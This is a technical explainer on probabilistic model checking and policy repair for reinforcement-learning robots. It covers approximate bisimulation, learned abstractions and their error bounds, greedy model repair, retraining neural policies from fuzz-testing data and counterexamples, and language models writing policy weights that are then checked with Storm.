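Merging states causes no error if they are *bisimilar*, meaning they have the same labels and the same probability of moving to each group of merged states. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) notes that Storm and other model checkers merge bisimilar states to save time. But a tiny change in one probability can stop two states from being bisimilar, so exact bisimilarity is of little use when the probabilities come from measurements.

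Bian and Abate therefore allow a tolerance. Suppose the states in each group have the same labels, and their probabilities of moving into any combination of groups differ by at most ε. Engineers can then replace each group with one of its members, and the probability of any event within k steps changes by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) gives a similar result for PCTL formulas, in which the error also grows linearly with the number of steps. The two situations in the passage differ by 0.4, so the bound after two steps is 0.64, which is too large to justify merging them under this condition.

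Bian and Abate tried their method on an invented weather model, in which the state consists of whether it rains and the humidity, a number between 0 and 1. They divided the humidity range into 1,000 intervals and computed a probability of 0.365437 for two rainy days in a row within the next three days. They give a margin of error of 0.003, although their theorem about the intervals guarantees only an error of at most 0.006. The exact probability is 0.365845, so the error was about 0.0004.

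The condition has to hold for every pair of states in a group, not just for nearest neighbours. Suppose 101 states have crash probabilities of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Each probability differs from the next by only 0.01, so software that keeps merging neighbours would put all the states in one group, including the one that never crashes and the one that always does. Bian and Abate use a similar sequence of states to show that a weaker definition of approximate bisimulation, which other researchers had used, can be completely wrong after two steps.

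### Learning the abstraction from runs

All of this requires knowing how the real transition probabilities differ within a group, and for most robots those probabilities are unknown. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) instead learn an abstraction from runs of a trained policy and estimate the abstraction's error from further runs.

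A trained encoder turns each continuous state into a code of 9 to 16 bits, which allows between 512 and 65,536 codes. The labels are part of the code, so a safe state and an unsafe one never share a code. The *latent model* gives the probability of each next code. A *distilled policy* learns to imitate the original policy but takes only the code as input. Together, the latent model and the distilled policy form a finite Markov chain.

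The *transition loss* L measures how well the latent model predicts the real environment. It is the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions over next codes, averaged over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment.

Delgrange and colleagues use L to bound the *bisimulation distance* between a real state and its code. This distance is 1 if two states have different labels. Otherwise it is the discount factor γ times the average distance between their next states, with outcomes paired to make that average as small as possible. Bisimilar states have distance 0. For the two situations in the passage, under the best pairing, both robots reach the same next state with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4, one crashes and the other reaches the goal. If γ is 0.99, their distance is 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396.

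On average over the states that the distilled policy visits, the distance between a state and its code is at most

γL / (1 − γ)

The same bound applies to the average error in the discounted probability of reaching a set of states. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 99L, which has the same form as the bound Hε with a horizon of H = 99 steps.

For two particular states that share a code, the bound is much weaker. It becomes

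γL / (1 − γ) × (1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t))

where ξ(s) and ξ(t) are the fractions of time the policy spends in each. If these are 9% and 1%, the last factor is 111, and L would have to be about one in a million to guarantee that the two states' risks differ by at most 0.01. The guarantee is weakest for rarely visited states, which are often the dangerous ones.

To estimate L, the software runs the distilled policy in the real environment, records 1 minus the predicted probability of the code that actually comes next, and averages over all steps. The number of steps needed for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ is

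T = ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

For the values used in the experiments, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this is about 33,400 steps. However, the formula comes from an inequality for independent samples, and consecutive steps of a run are not independent. The final bound also multiplies any error in L by 99, so estimating the bound to within 0.01 would take about 330 million steps.

### What the learned models guarantee

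In the 2021 experiments, L was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) improved the training method, which made distillation up to ten times faster. The new method's design also keeps the encoder from giving almost every state the same code, which previously required special measures. The table shows the paper's results for γ = 0.99, with the bound 99L added.

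| Task | Codes | Transition loss L | Bound 99L | Computed discounted failure probability | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 | 3.71 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 | 2.84 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 | 2.22 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 | 4.33 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so bounds between 13 and 64 guarantee nothing about the failure probabilities. The computed values may still be accurate. The last column compares the return computed from the latent model with the average return in real runs. For LunarLander the two are very close, but this is weak evidence about rare failures.

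Part of the problem is that the estimate of L is too high when the latent model is random. Suppose the next code depends on a fair coin toss and the latent model correctly gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. The true loss is 0, but the software records 0.5 at every step. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge this effect, and the true losses may be much smaller than those in the table.

A tighter bound alone wouldn't help much. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the tightest possible version of a related bound on how model errors affect discounted rewards. The original version becomes meaningless at the high discount factors common in reinforcement learning. For a discounted failure probability, the side-by-side argument gives γε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)), which never exceeds 1. But if LunarLander's loss of 0.131 applied in every state, the bound would still be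 0.93.

Discounting also makes late failures look less likely. At γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 counts as 0.13 of a failure. CartPole's 0.032 would be the true failure probability if all failures happened at the start, but the true probability would be 0.24 if they all happened at step 200. Engineers can't directly compare these figures with a requirement such as `P<=0.03 [ F "crash" ]`, because it has no discounting.

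The guarantees apply only to the distilled policy, so the robot has to run that policy together with the encoder. In most of the experiments, the distilled policy eventually earned about as much reward as the original, though this doesn't show that it is as safe. Delgrange and colleagues found it laborious to distil policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots. If engineers repair the distilled policy, it may visit different states, so they have to measure L again.

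### Comparing the chain with new runs

The most direct test is to run the policy again and compare the results with the chain's predictions. The runs have to be new because a chain estimated from complete runs always reproduces the crash rate of those runs.

For the repaired robot, the chain predicts about 6 crashes in 200 runs. With the real crash probability of 0.0779, the engineers would see about 16. If the chain were right, the chance of 16 or more would be less than 1 in 2,000, so 200 runs would normally be enough to expose the merging error. Confirming a correct prediction can take far more runs. If the real probability were 0.0292, showing that it is below 0.03 would take more than 100,000. It therefore makes sense to aim for a computed risk well below the limit.

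Comparing individual transitions can show where the chain is wrong. In those 200 runs, the robot enters the passage about 61 times. The chain predicts 3 crashes there, but the engineers would see about 13. As with the interval model, checking many transitions at once requires a stricter confidence level. Engineers can also use a second set of runs to recheck the suspicious transitions.

Engineers can look for hidden variables by grouping visits to a state by what happened before each visit. In the box example, about 160 of 4,000 passage entries follow a return. If the Markov property held, about 8 of these would end in a crash, but the actual number would be about 72.

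Another test is to train a classifier to tell real runs from runs generated by the chain. Bian and Abate show that if the probabilities of all events within the horizon differ by at most f, no classifier can be right more than 1/2 + f/2 of the time on an equal mix of both. If a classifier is right 60% of the time on new runs, some event must differ in probability by at least 0.2. A classifier that does no better than guessing doesn't prove the chain is accurate, since a better classifier might tell the runs apart.

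New runs in the simulator can reveal wrongly merged states and variables missing from the chain, but only runs on the real robot can reveal errors in the simulator itself. Engineers have to keep comparing the chain with the robot's behavior after deployment to detect later changes in the environment.

Engineers can also split the states further, rebuild the chain and see whether the result changes. If they split the passage by speed and record how often the repaired policy enters at each speed, the crash probability rises from 0.0292 to 0.0779. They can keep splitting until the result stabilises, although each split leaves fewer visits per state. A stable result can still be wrong if no split uses the variable that matters. For example, if the risk depends only on speed, splitting the passage by position gives a crash probability of 0.05 in every part, and the result stays at 0.0292 however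 finely they divide it.

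## Repairing the policy by changing probabilities in the Markov chain

Once a chain has passed these tests, engineers can use it to find changes to a policy that fails the requirement. The robot with two routes, for example, crashes with probability 0.0458, which is above its limit of 0.03. Engineers can treat some of the chain's probabilities as unknowns and calculate values that bring the risk under the limit, instead of retraining the policy. *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2011) defined this problem as *model repair*.

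### Model repair as an optimisation problem

The engineer first chooses which transitions may change. The repaired chain has the transition probabilities

P′(s, s′) = P(s, s′) + Z(s, s′)

where each entry of Z is either 0 or a weighted sum of parameters v₁, v₂ and so on. Every row of Z adds up to 0, so the probabilities leaving a state still add up to 1. The repair may not create a new transition or reduce an existing one to 0. Many parameter values may satisfy the requirement, and the aim is to find the ones with the lowest cost. The cost is typically a weighted sum of squares, w₁v₁² + w₂v₂² + …, in which a large weight discourages changes to that parameter.

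Software first solves the equations for the reachability probability with the parameters left as symbols. It eliminates the states one at a time, which produces a *rational function* (one polynomial divided by another) that gives the probability for any parameter values. An optimiser then searches for the parameter values that minimise the objective function while keeping the probability within the bound.

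Bartocci and colleagues demonstrate the method on a procedure by Knuth and Yao that simulates a die with coin tosses. With a fair coin, the probability of rolling a 1 is 1/6, and the repair must reduce it to at most 1/8. If every toss uses the same coin, which lands heads with probability x, the probability of rolling a 1 simplifies to x²/(1 + x). The smallest change that meets the bound lowers x from 0.5 to about 0.4215. With three different coins there are many solutions, and the weights determine which coin changes most.

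Sometimes no repair exists. In another of their examples, the probability of reaching the target states is (8v² + 2)/(4v² + 3). The original chain, where v = 0, already gives the minimum of 2/3, so the optimiser can't meet any limit below that.

### Changing the policy but not the physics

For a robot, it matters which transitions the engineer makes adjustable. If the optimiser could change any of them, it could lower the crash probability in the passage from 0.05 to 0.031, and the robot would meet its requirement. A method that minimises the size of the change would choose this reduction of 0.019 over a large change in the policy, even though no policy can make the passage itself safer.

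The parameters therefore have to apply to the action probabilities. If v(s, a) is the change in the probability of action a in state s, and these changes add up to 0 in every state, then

Z(s, s′) = Σₐ v(s, a) · T(s, a, s′)

The environment's probabilities T stay fixed, so every repaired chain corresponds to a policy that the robot could actually follow.

The robot has a choice only in s0, where it takes the passage with probability q. Its crash probability as a function of q is

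p0(q) = (0.0196 + 0.0304q) / (1 − 0.05q)

The numerator is the risk from one choice of route, and the denominator accounts for the times the robot comes back and chooses again. The function increases with q and reaches 0.03 at q = 0.326, so the least-cost repair lowers q from 0.8 to 0.326. At q = 0 the risk is still 0.0196, the minimum from the `Pmin` query, so to meet a limit of 0.01 the engineers would have to change the robot or the building.

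The smallest repair leaves no safety margin, because it brings the crash probability exactly to the limit. If the detour's crash probability were 0.011 per step instead of 0.010, the repaired robot would crash with probability 0.0313, which exceeds the limit. Repairing to a stricter target leaves a margin. For example, a target of 0.025 requires q = 0.17.

They also have to recheck the robot's other requirements. At q = 0.326 the robot reaches the goal within five steps with probability 0.929, down from 0.9395. This still meets the earlier requirement of 0.9, but the optimisation problem didn't include that requirement, so the repair could have violated it.

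### Greedy local repair

Computing the rational function is the slowest step in model repair. Bartocci and colleagues applied the method to an attack that causes an internet name server to direct users to a malicious site. Choosing port numbers at random from a range makes the attack less likely to succeed, and they calculated how large the range must be to keep the probability of success at or below 0.05. Computing the function took 0.4 seconds for a model with 10 states, about 2 minutes for 2,350 states and almost 9 hours for 14,992 states. The optimisation did not slow down as the models grew.

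Four years later, Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, avoided the rational function altogether. In their method, a model checker computes the current risk x(s) of every state. The software then picks a state and moves some probability from its more dangerous next states to its less dangerous ones. The new probabilities P′ must satisfy

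Σ P′(s, s′) · x(s′) < Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

where both sums run over all next states and x comes from the chain before the change. All other states keep their probabilities, and the repair again may not add or remove transitions. The model checker then recomputes the risks, and the cycle repeats until the chain meets the limit or no state can improve.

The robot's crash risk is 0.0523 if it takes the passage and 0.0196 if it takes the detour. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the weighted average in s0 from 0.0458 to 0.0425, so the step satisfies the condition. The robot's actual risk falls slightly further, to 0.0424, because the lower q also applies whenever the robot returns to s0. After five steps of this size, q is 0.3 and the crash probability is 0.0292, so the robot passes the check.

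Such a step never makes any state more dangerous. If a robot follows the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards, the condition guarantees that its risk is lower from the changed state and the same from every other state. If it follows the new policy for two steps, the risks it faces after the first step are nowhere higher than the old ones, so its total risk can't be higher either. The same argument extends to any number of steps, so the new policy is at least as safe as the old one from every state. In reinforcement learning, this argument also shows that a policy improves when it switches to actions with higher values.

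Pathak and colleagues also prove a completeness theorem, which states that if no local repair is possible, the chain has the lowest risk that the parameters allow. They add that in an endless series of repairs, the probability moved per step must shrink towards 0. The software therefore has to move at least a fixed minimum in each step, or as much as the parameters allow if that is less. Without this rule, it could lower q by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, so that q would never fall below 0.6 and the risk would stay above 0.039.

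"Lowest risk" here means lowest among chains with the same transitions. The robot's q can get close to 0 but can't reach it, because that would remove the transition to the passage. In practice the engineer sets a minimum such as 0.01, and the repair stops there.

The order of repairs affects how quickly the software can repair the policy. The software follows the most probable path from the start to an unsafe state and looks for a state on it that it can repair, preferably near the end. If it repaired an early state first, repairs further along the path would change the risks on which the early repair depended, and the software might have to undo that repair.

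### Results on grids

Pathak and colleagues tested the method on reinforcement learning policies for robots that had to cross a square grid without entering "fatal" states. The limit was 0.001, and the time limit was 45 minutes. The software could change the action probabilities in each state independently. The next table shows most of the results. "Batch" is the number of repairs between two runs of the model checker.

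| Grid | States | Batch | Risk before | Risk after | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 4,097 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 53 | 3 |
| 128×128 | 16,385 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.001 | 80 | 24 |
| 256×256 | 65,537 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.000 | 111 | 193 |
| 512×512 | 262,145 | 1 | 0.168 | 0.101 | 60 | timeout |
| 512×512 | 262,145 | 20 | 0.168 | 0 | 11 | 167 |
| 1024×1024 | 1,048,577 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 3 | timeout |
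| 1024×1024 | 1,048,577 | 100 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 3 | 407 |

On the 64×64 grid, the repair changed only 427 of 32,003 transitions. Changing the probabilities took a few thousandths of a second in total, while almost all the time went into model checking and choosing the next state. On the largest grid, the software made only three repairs in 45 minutes when it checked the chain after each one.

Working in batches helps because the condition also covers changes to several states at once, so a batch can't raise the risk, though it can lower it more than necessary. On the 512×512 grid, the final risk rounds to 0, which suggests that the repair changed more of the policy than the risk limit required. On the largest grid, Pathak and colleagues report that the repair finished within the time limit, but the final risk of 0.036 is 36 times the target. The method clearly worked with up to about 260,000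 states and made only partial progress with a million.

The results don't include how often the repaired robots still reached their goals. Pathak and colleagues later acknowledged that greedy repair can account for rewards only heuristically and to a limited extent. The method is designed to keep changes small, but a small change to an important choice can still make the robot much slower.

### Staying close to a person's choices

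In *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016) used greedy repair to correct a person's steering. In their simulation, a person drives a wheelchair across a room while a robotic vacuum cleaner moves around at random, and software blends its own commands with the person's. They estimated each participant's policy from recorded commands, then sought a policy that meets the safety requirement while keeping the largest change to any action probability as small as possible.

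This problem is nonlinear because it multiplies unknown action probabilities by unknown risks. Jansen and colleagues therefore repair the chain first and insert its risks as known numbers, which leaves a linear program that standard software can solve for the action probabilities. During the repair, they keep each transition probability between the lowest and highest values that any single action gives it.

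These limits don't guarantee that any policy produces the repaired chain. Suppose one action leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to a crash with probability 0.1, and another leads to the goal or back to the start with probability 0.5 each. The limits allow a repaired state that leads to the goal with probability 0.9, back to the start with probability 0.1 and never to a crash. No mixture of the two actions gives these probabilities. Putting the parameters directly on the action probabilities avoids the problem.

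One participant's own policy on an 8×8 grid reached the exit safely with probability 0.546, below the required 0.7. The blended policy achieved 0.747 without changing any action probability by more than 0.27. Since 0.747 is well above the requirement, a smaller change might have been enough. A model with 14,400 states took about 4 minutes, but one with 82,944 states and 5.3 million transitions ran out of memory on a computer with 8 GB.

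### Lowering the learned values of risky actions

The air hockey policy gets its action probabilities from learned values through softmax, so a repair can lower the values of risky actions. A counterexample shows which actions lead to the unsafe states. Pathak and colleagues proposed using counterexamples to change the learned values or the rewards during training, so that learning moves towards safe policies even if they earn less reward. The repair loop checks the policy, lowers the values of actions on the counterexample's paths, recomputes the probabilities and checks again.

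Suppose the robot has learned values of 0.844 for the passage and 0.805 for the detour, κ is 36, and the loop lowers values by 0.01 per round. At first, the path through the passage is a complete counterexample, so the loop lowers only the passage's value. After three rounds, q is 0.58 and the crash probability is 0.0384. The path through the passage now has probability 0.029, which is below the limit, so the counterexample also needs the direct crash on the detour. If the loop then lowers both values by 0.01, the difference between them stays the same. Softmax depends only on that difference, so the policy doesn't change and the loop is stuck.

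The loop therefore has to compare the actions' risks, as greedy repair does. At this point the passage has a risk of 0.052 and the detour has a risk of 0.0196, so the loop should lower only the passage's value. Three more rounds bring q to 0.32 and the crash probability to 0.0298.

Pathak and colleagues describe the repairs in their robot studies as greedy local changes made until the policy meets its requirements. In later work on verification and repair, Tacchella considers a taxonomy of repair approaches and reports that the proposed method is more effective than comparable ones. The test domain was artificial, so this is limited evidence about which approach would work best on a real robot.

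### When another agent's choices stay open

If the model leaves open the choices of a second robot in the corridor, the repair has to work for everything that robot might do. Chen, Hahn and colleagues explain in *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) that a single rational function is no longer guaranteed to exist, because the worst behaviour can change with the parameters and each worst behaviour has its own function. If our robot usually takes the passage, the second robot might do the most harm by blocking it, but after a repair the second robot might do more harm on the detour.

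Chen and colleagues offer two kinds of approximate method. The first divides the space of parameter values into rectangles and tries to prove, for each one, that the requirement holds for all of its values or for none. It splits undecided rectangles until they make up only a small part of the space. This gives upper and lower bounds on the cost of the best repair. The second samples parameter values at random and concentrates on promising areas, which is faster but gives no lower bound.

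The test case for both methods was a virus that spreads through a network of nine computers and can choose which neighbour to attack next. In the original 809-state model, the virus needs at least 16 attacks on average to reach a particular computer, but the requirement was 20. The repair could raise two detection probabilities, both initially 0.5. The rectangle method took two minutes and met the requirement by raising each by about 0.1, at a cost of 0.0204. The best sampling method usually took four to six seconds and produced repairs with costs between 0.0200 and 0.0204.

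### Deterministic policies and later synthesis methods

Model repair in its original form can do little to fix a deterministic policy because it is not allowed to add transitions. If the robot always takes the passage, for example, the chain has no transition from s0 to the detour. Engineers could first make the policy slightly random or use a method that allows new transitions.

*Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2019) describes two such methods. The engineer writes a model with "holes" and lists a finite number of options for each. Filling every hole gives one candidate chain, and the software searches for a candidate that meets the requirement, possibly within a budget.

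Suppose a building has ten junctions and the robot must always take either the passage or the detour at each. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate policies. One method checks a single candidate and, if it fails, extracts a critical subsystem. If this subsystem depends only on taking the passage at junctions 1 and 3, every candidate that does so also fails, and the software can discard all 256 of them at once. The other method starts with all the candidates and computes a range that contains all their risks. If the whole range lies above the limit, no candidate works, and if it lies below the limit, they all do. Otherwise the software splits the candidates into smaller groups and repeats the calculation for each group.

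The search is unnecessary when the choices at different junctions are independent and only the risk matters, because the `Pmin` query finds the safest policy directly. It is useful when choices depend on each other, for example when the robot's sensors can't distinguish two junctions, so it has to act the same way at both. Češka and colleagues note that even deciding whether any candidate meets the requirement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

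### Why a repaired table is not a repaired network

Greedy repair produces a table with new action probabilities for each state. A robot with a manageable number of discrete states can use this table as its policy. In a neural network, however, the same weights determine the action probabilities in every state, so a change that makes the robot avoid one passage may also change its choices elsewhere.

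Pathak and colleagues also state their completeness theorem for parameters shared between states, but it does not hold there. Suppose a run goes to state A with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1. The crash probability is 0.5 − x in A and 0.5 + x in B, where x can be anything from −0.4 to 0.4. At x = 0 the total risk is 0.5, and x = 0.4 would reduce it to its minimum of 0.18. But every change to x makes either A or B more dangerous, which violates the local repair condition. The algorithm therefore stops at a total risk of 0.5.

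In their experiments with shared parameters, the repair met the limit on all six models of unreliable circuits but on none of the six models of an anonymity protocol. On the protocol models, it usually ended above the limit by 0.02 or less, but once it ended with a probability of 0.416 against a limit of 0.332. These models had only one or two shared parameters, whereas a policy network has thousands.

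Engineers can instead train the network to imitate the repaired table, but it will not do so exactly. If the robot then takes the passage with probability 0.35 rather than 0.326, its crash probability is 0.0308 and the policy fails the check. Using a stricter limit during the repair leaves room for such errors.

A more serious problem is that one state of the chain can stand for many real situations, and the table doesn't specify how the network should act in each. In the earlier example with slow and fast entries, the original robot enters the passage slowly with probability 0.72 and fast with probability 0.08. The network could reach q = 0.326 by giving up only slow entries, which would raise the crash probability from 4.6% to 4.9%. If it gave up all the fast entries and enough of the slow ones, the crash probability would be 1.7%. A better repair would replace only the fast entries with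 the detour. The robot would still use the passage 72% of the time, and its crash probability would be 1.3%, but the engineers can find this repair only if the chain distinguishes the two speeds.

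## Repairing a neural network policy and checking it again

A neural network does not store a separate entry for each state, so greedy repair has no entries to change. Engineers can instead retrain the network, edit its weights, or add a patch that overrides it in certain states. Each method produces a new policy with a new Markov chain, so the old crash probability no longer applies.

### How fixing one state can break another

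Suppose a robot passes two junctions and takes either a passage or a detour at each. At junction 1, the crash probability is 0.05 for the passage and 0.01 for the detour. At junction 2, it is 0.01 for the passage and 0.10 for the detour. A network with two weights, a and b, computes a score for the passage, which is a + b at junction 1 and just a at junction 2. The robot takes the passage if the score is positive. After training, both weights are 1, so the robot takes both passages and crashes with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.0595.

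The engineers want the robot to take the detour at junction 1. If they retrain on that junction alone, gradient descent lowers both weights equally, and the score at junction 1 becomes negative once each has fallen by slightly more than 1. But the score at junction 2 is then negative too, so the robot takes both detours and its crash probability rises to 0.109. Lowering only b, by slightly more than 2, would fix junction 1 without affecting junction 2, and the crash probability would be 0.0199.

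Large networks have the same problem. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a few training updates can change an Atari agent's preferred action in a large fraction of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyses how such changes in the value estimates and in the policy feed into each other over successive updates. Both papers study ordinary training, but repair by retraining uses the same kind of updates.

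The old chain contains only states that the old policy reaches, so a single changed action could lead to states that nobody has checked. Engineers therefore have to build a new chain and check every requirement on it, including those the old policy met. For the James Bond model, building the chains alone would take about five and a half hours over ten rounds of repair.

Repeated checks need extra care if they rely on sampled runs. If ten unsafe versions of a policy are each tested at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes by luck can be as high as 40%. Engineers who expect ten rounds should use new runs each time and a confidence level of 99.5%. Computing the probability from a written model avoids this problem.

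### Retraining on demonstrations from fuzz testing

Fuzz testing means running a program on many randomly altered inputs to see what happens. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, used it to produce examples of safe behaviour for retraining. Their method works like this:

1. A search program tries out actions and backs up whenever it reaches an unsafe state, until it has one successful run. It marks the points it backed up to as *boundary states*, since they are close to danger but still allow success.
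2. A genetic algorithm randomly alters this run over many generations, favouring variants that earn a high reward or reach new states. The successful variants become demonstrations.
3. To test the policy, the software replays the original run up to a boundary state and then lets the policy take over for a fixed number of steps. About one action in a hundred is random.
4. If a test fails, the software collects demonstrations that pass near that state. It retrains the network on these and on the policy's own earlier behaviour, raising the share of demonstrations gradually from zero to one half so that the policy doesn't change abruptly.
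5. The software tests the new policy and repeats the repair if necessary.

Tappler and colleagues repaired agents that play Super Mario Bros., with five repair runs per level. On level 4, the first round fixed most of the failing tests but caused new failures elsewhere, and the agent became less safe overall. After the second round, only one test still failed, in three of the five runs. On level 3, the first round brought test failures close to zero, but the reward was low because the agent now failed at a point that no test covered. Adding demonstrations from near that point fixed this in the second round. Training the original agents for another 15,000 episodes did not make them safer.

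They also repaired an agent that had to cross several rooms without stepping into lava. It failed 0.6% of the tests afterwards. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper's text gives a failure rate of 16% before the repair but the axis of its chart ends at 3%.

This method needs only a simulator that reports the reward and whether a run was unsafe. Its evidence comes entirely from tests that start in situations chosen for being dangerous, so the share of failed tests is not the probability that a whole run ends in a crash. To get that probability, engineers would have to build a Markov chain or sample complete runs.

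### Retraining on counterexamples with a safety critic

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, start from a verifier's output instead of tests. A counterexample here is a starting state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. Let c(s) be a number that is negative exactly when state s is unsafe, such as the distance to a wall in the earlier example. The safety value of a starting state is the lowest c along the run:

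V(s₀) = min c(sₜ), taken over all steps t

If the robot's distances from the wall are 2, 0.5 and −1 metres, V is −1 and the run is unsafe. The repair should maximise the expected return while making V at least 0 for every known counterexample.

Computing V means simulating a whole run for every candidate network, and the gradients can become very large because the run applies the same network many times. Boetius and Leue therefore train a second network, the *safety critic*, to predict V. They retrain the critic until it gives every current counterexample a negative value, then retrain the policy until the critic gives each one a value of at least 0. The critic can be wrong, so they repeat both steps until none of them is still a counterexample. The verifier then searches for new counterexamples.

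This procedure can return the policy to its original, unsafe weights. Once the policy has changed, the critic no longer trains on the original failures, so it may start to rate those weights as safe. Keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this.

If the loop ends, and the verifier finds a counterexample for every unsafe policy, the final policy is safe from every starting state. But the loop isn't guaranteed to end, and Boetius and Leue describe no experiments. They also assume deterministic transitions. The robot with two routes can crash under any policy that tries to reach the goal, so the critic would have to predict the crash probability instead of V. A model checker could provide the training data, since it computes that probability for every state in the chain.

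### Changing the reward or the data

Engineers can also change what the policy learns from. *Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this on small MDPs without neural networks. In one example, a car approaches a van in the right lane and has to overtake it. The reward is a weighted sum of three features: the lane, the distance from the nearest unsafe state, and whether the car has finished the manoeuvre. Ghosh and colleagues estimated the weights from an expert's run, but the best policy for this reward drove into the van from the position just behind it.

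The repair looks for the smallest change to the reward weights that makes changing lanes more valuable than driving on in that position. Raising the weight on distance from 0.29 to 0.39 was enough. The car now also returns to the right lane one position earlier, a change the repair did not target. This was harmless, but it shows that changing the reward can have side effects, just as changing a network's weights can. The old policy already changed lanes at the start of the road, so a car starting there would never have reached the position with the bad decision. A model checker would therefore have given the old policy a crash probability of 0 from that start, even before the repair.

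Data repair removes records until a model learned from the rest satisfies the requirement. In the second example, nine sensors pass a message along, and the requirement limits the average number of forwarding attempts to 19. In the forwarding data, 40% of attempts succeeded. The repair gave failed attempts about one hundred-thousandth the weight of successful ones, which raised the estimated success rate to almost 100%. The learned model then met the limit, but the real sensors were no more reliable than before.

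Ghosh and colleagues intend data repair for noisy or corrupt records, and it makes sense only if engineers have independent evidence that the records are wrong. For the robot with two routes, the same method could delete the two crashes from the 40 recorded passage visits. The estimated risk in the passage would then be 0, but the robot would still crash just as often.

### Fixing faults without undoing earlier fixes

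A newer loop, presented in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2026), combines fuzzing, repair and formal verification. Its policies are made of about 20 decision trees instead of a neural network. Each state leads to one leaf in every tree, and the policy picks the action with the highest total value across those leaves. Changing the action in one state therefore involves about 20 leaves, whereas in a neural network any weight could matter.

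Fuzzing first finds unsafe runs. The software then searches each run for *faults*, the decisions that gave up the last guaranteed way to stay safe. A solver makes the smallest change to the leaf values needed for the policy to choose a different action in every fault state found so far. Because all earlier faults stay in the problem, a later repair can't bring them back. When fuzzing finds no new faults, a verifier checks the policy.

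A verifier proved the final policy safe in six of the 21 benchmark problems. In one logistics problem, the original policy could fail from every starting state. The loop fixed 2,574 faults over 22 rounds, and the final policy was provably safe. When Cascioli and colleagues instead overrode only those 2,574 decisions, the policy was still unsafe from every starting state. Sharing leaves between states helped in this problem because the fixes carried over to similar states that fuzzing had not found.

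Such a proof means that no unsafe run exists. Cascioli and colleagues leave to future work the case where failures are allowed as long as their probability stays within a limit, such as 0.03. A fault would then be a decision after which the policy can no longer stay within the limit.

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents based on language models. The agent proposes several repairs for each of its failed runs, and a separate verifier scores them before they become training data. This verifier is not a model checker and does not compute a failure probability.

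### Editing the weights with a language model

Gross uses a language model instead of gradient descent to write every weight of a small policy network. Storm then computes the probability that the network meets the requirement.

This is possible because a few neurons can represent a rule exactly. If f is the amount of fuel in whole units, then

max(0, f − 3) − max(0, f − 4)

is 1 when f is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. A neuron in the next layer can combine several such conditions, and a large weight from it to one action makes the network choose that action whenever they all hold. Changing that weight then affects only the states where the rule applies. A network trained in the ordinary way rarely has such a tidy structure.

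The procedure has three steps:

1. The language model receives the PRISM code, the formula, a short description of the task and the shape of the network. It writes the weights and lists 5 to 20 states with the action it intends for each. The software runs the network on those states and asks for a correction if the actions differ.
2. Storm computes the best actions for every state. The language model receives up to 200 states in which the network picks a different action, and edits the weights. This step is optional and takes at most five rounds.
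3. COOL-MC builds the chain and Storm computes the probability. If the network fails, the language model receives the probability, the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states and one simulated episode, and edits the weights again. After at most five checks, the software returns the best network it has checked.

Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on the frozen lake, the taxi task and the stock market, running each combination three times. All 18 networks reached the best possible probability after the first step, so there was nothing to repair using the model checker's feedback.

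A further six runs added a safety requirement. The taxi had to finish two jobs without ever carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel:

`P>=1 [ !(passenger & fuel<4) U jobs_done=2 ]`

All six runs ended with a network that met this requirement. In one of them, the run mentioned earlier, a repair broke the requirement. The first network met it with probability 1, although it picked a best action in only 37.9% of the states. The second step raised this accuracy to 98.4% but lowered the probability to 0, and one round of editing with Storm's feedback restored it to 1.

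Accuracy is misleading here because it counts all states equally. At 98.4% accuracy, roughly 100 states still have a wrong action, and one of them is enough to make the policy fail if every run passes through it. Two of the networks from the first 18 runs picked a best action in only 39% of the states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because no mistake in the states they reached prevented it.

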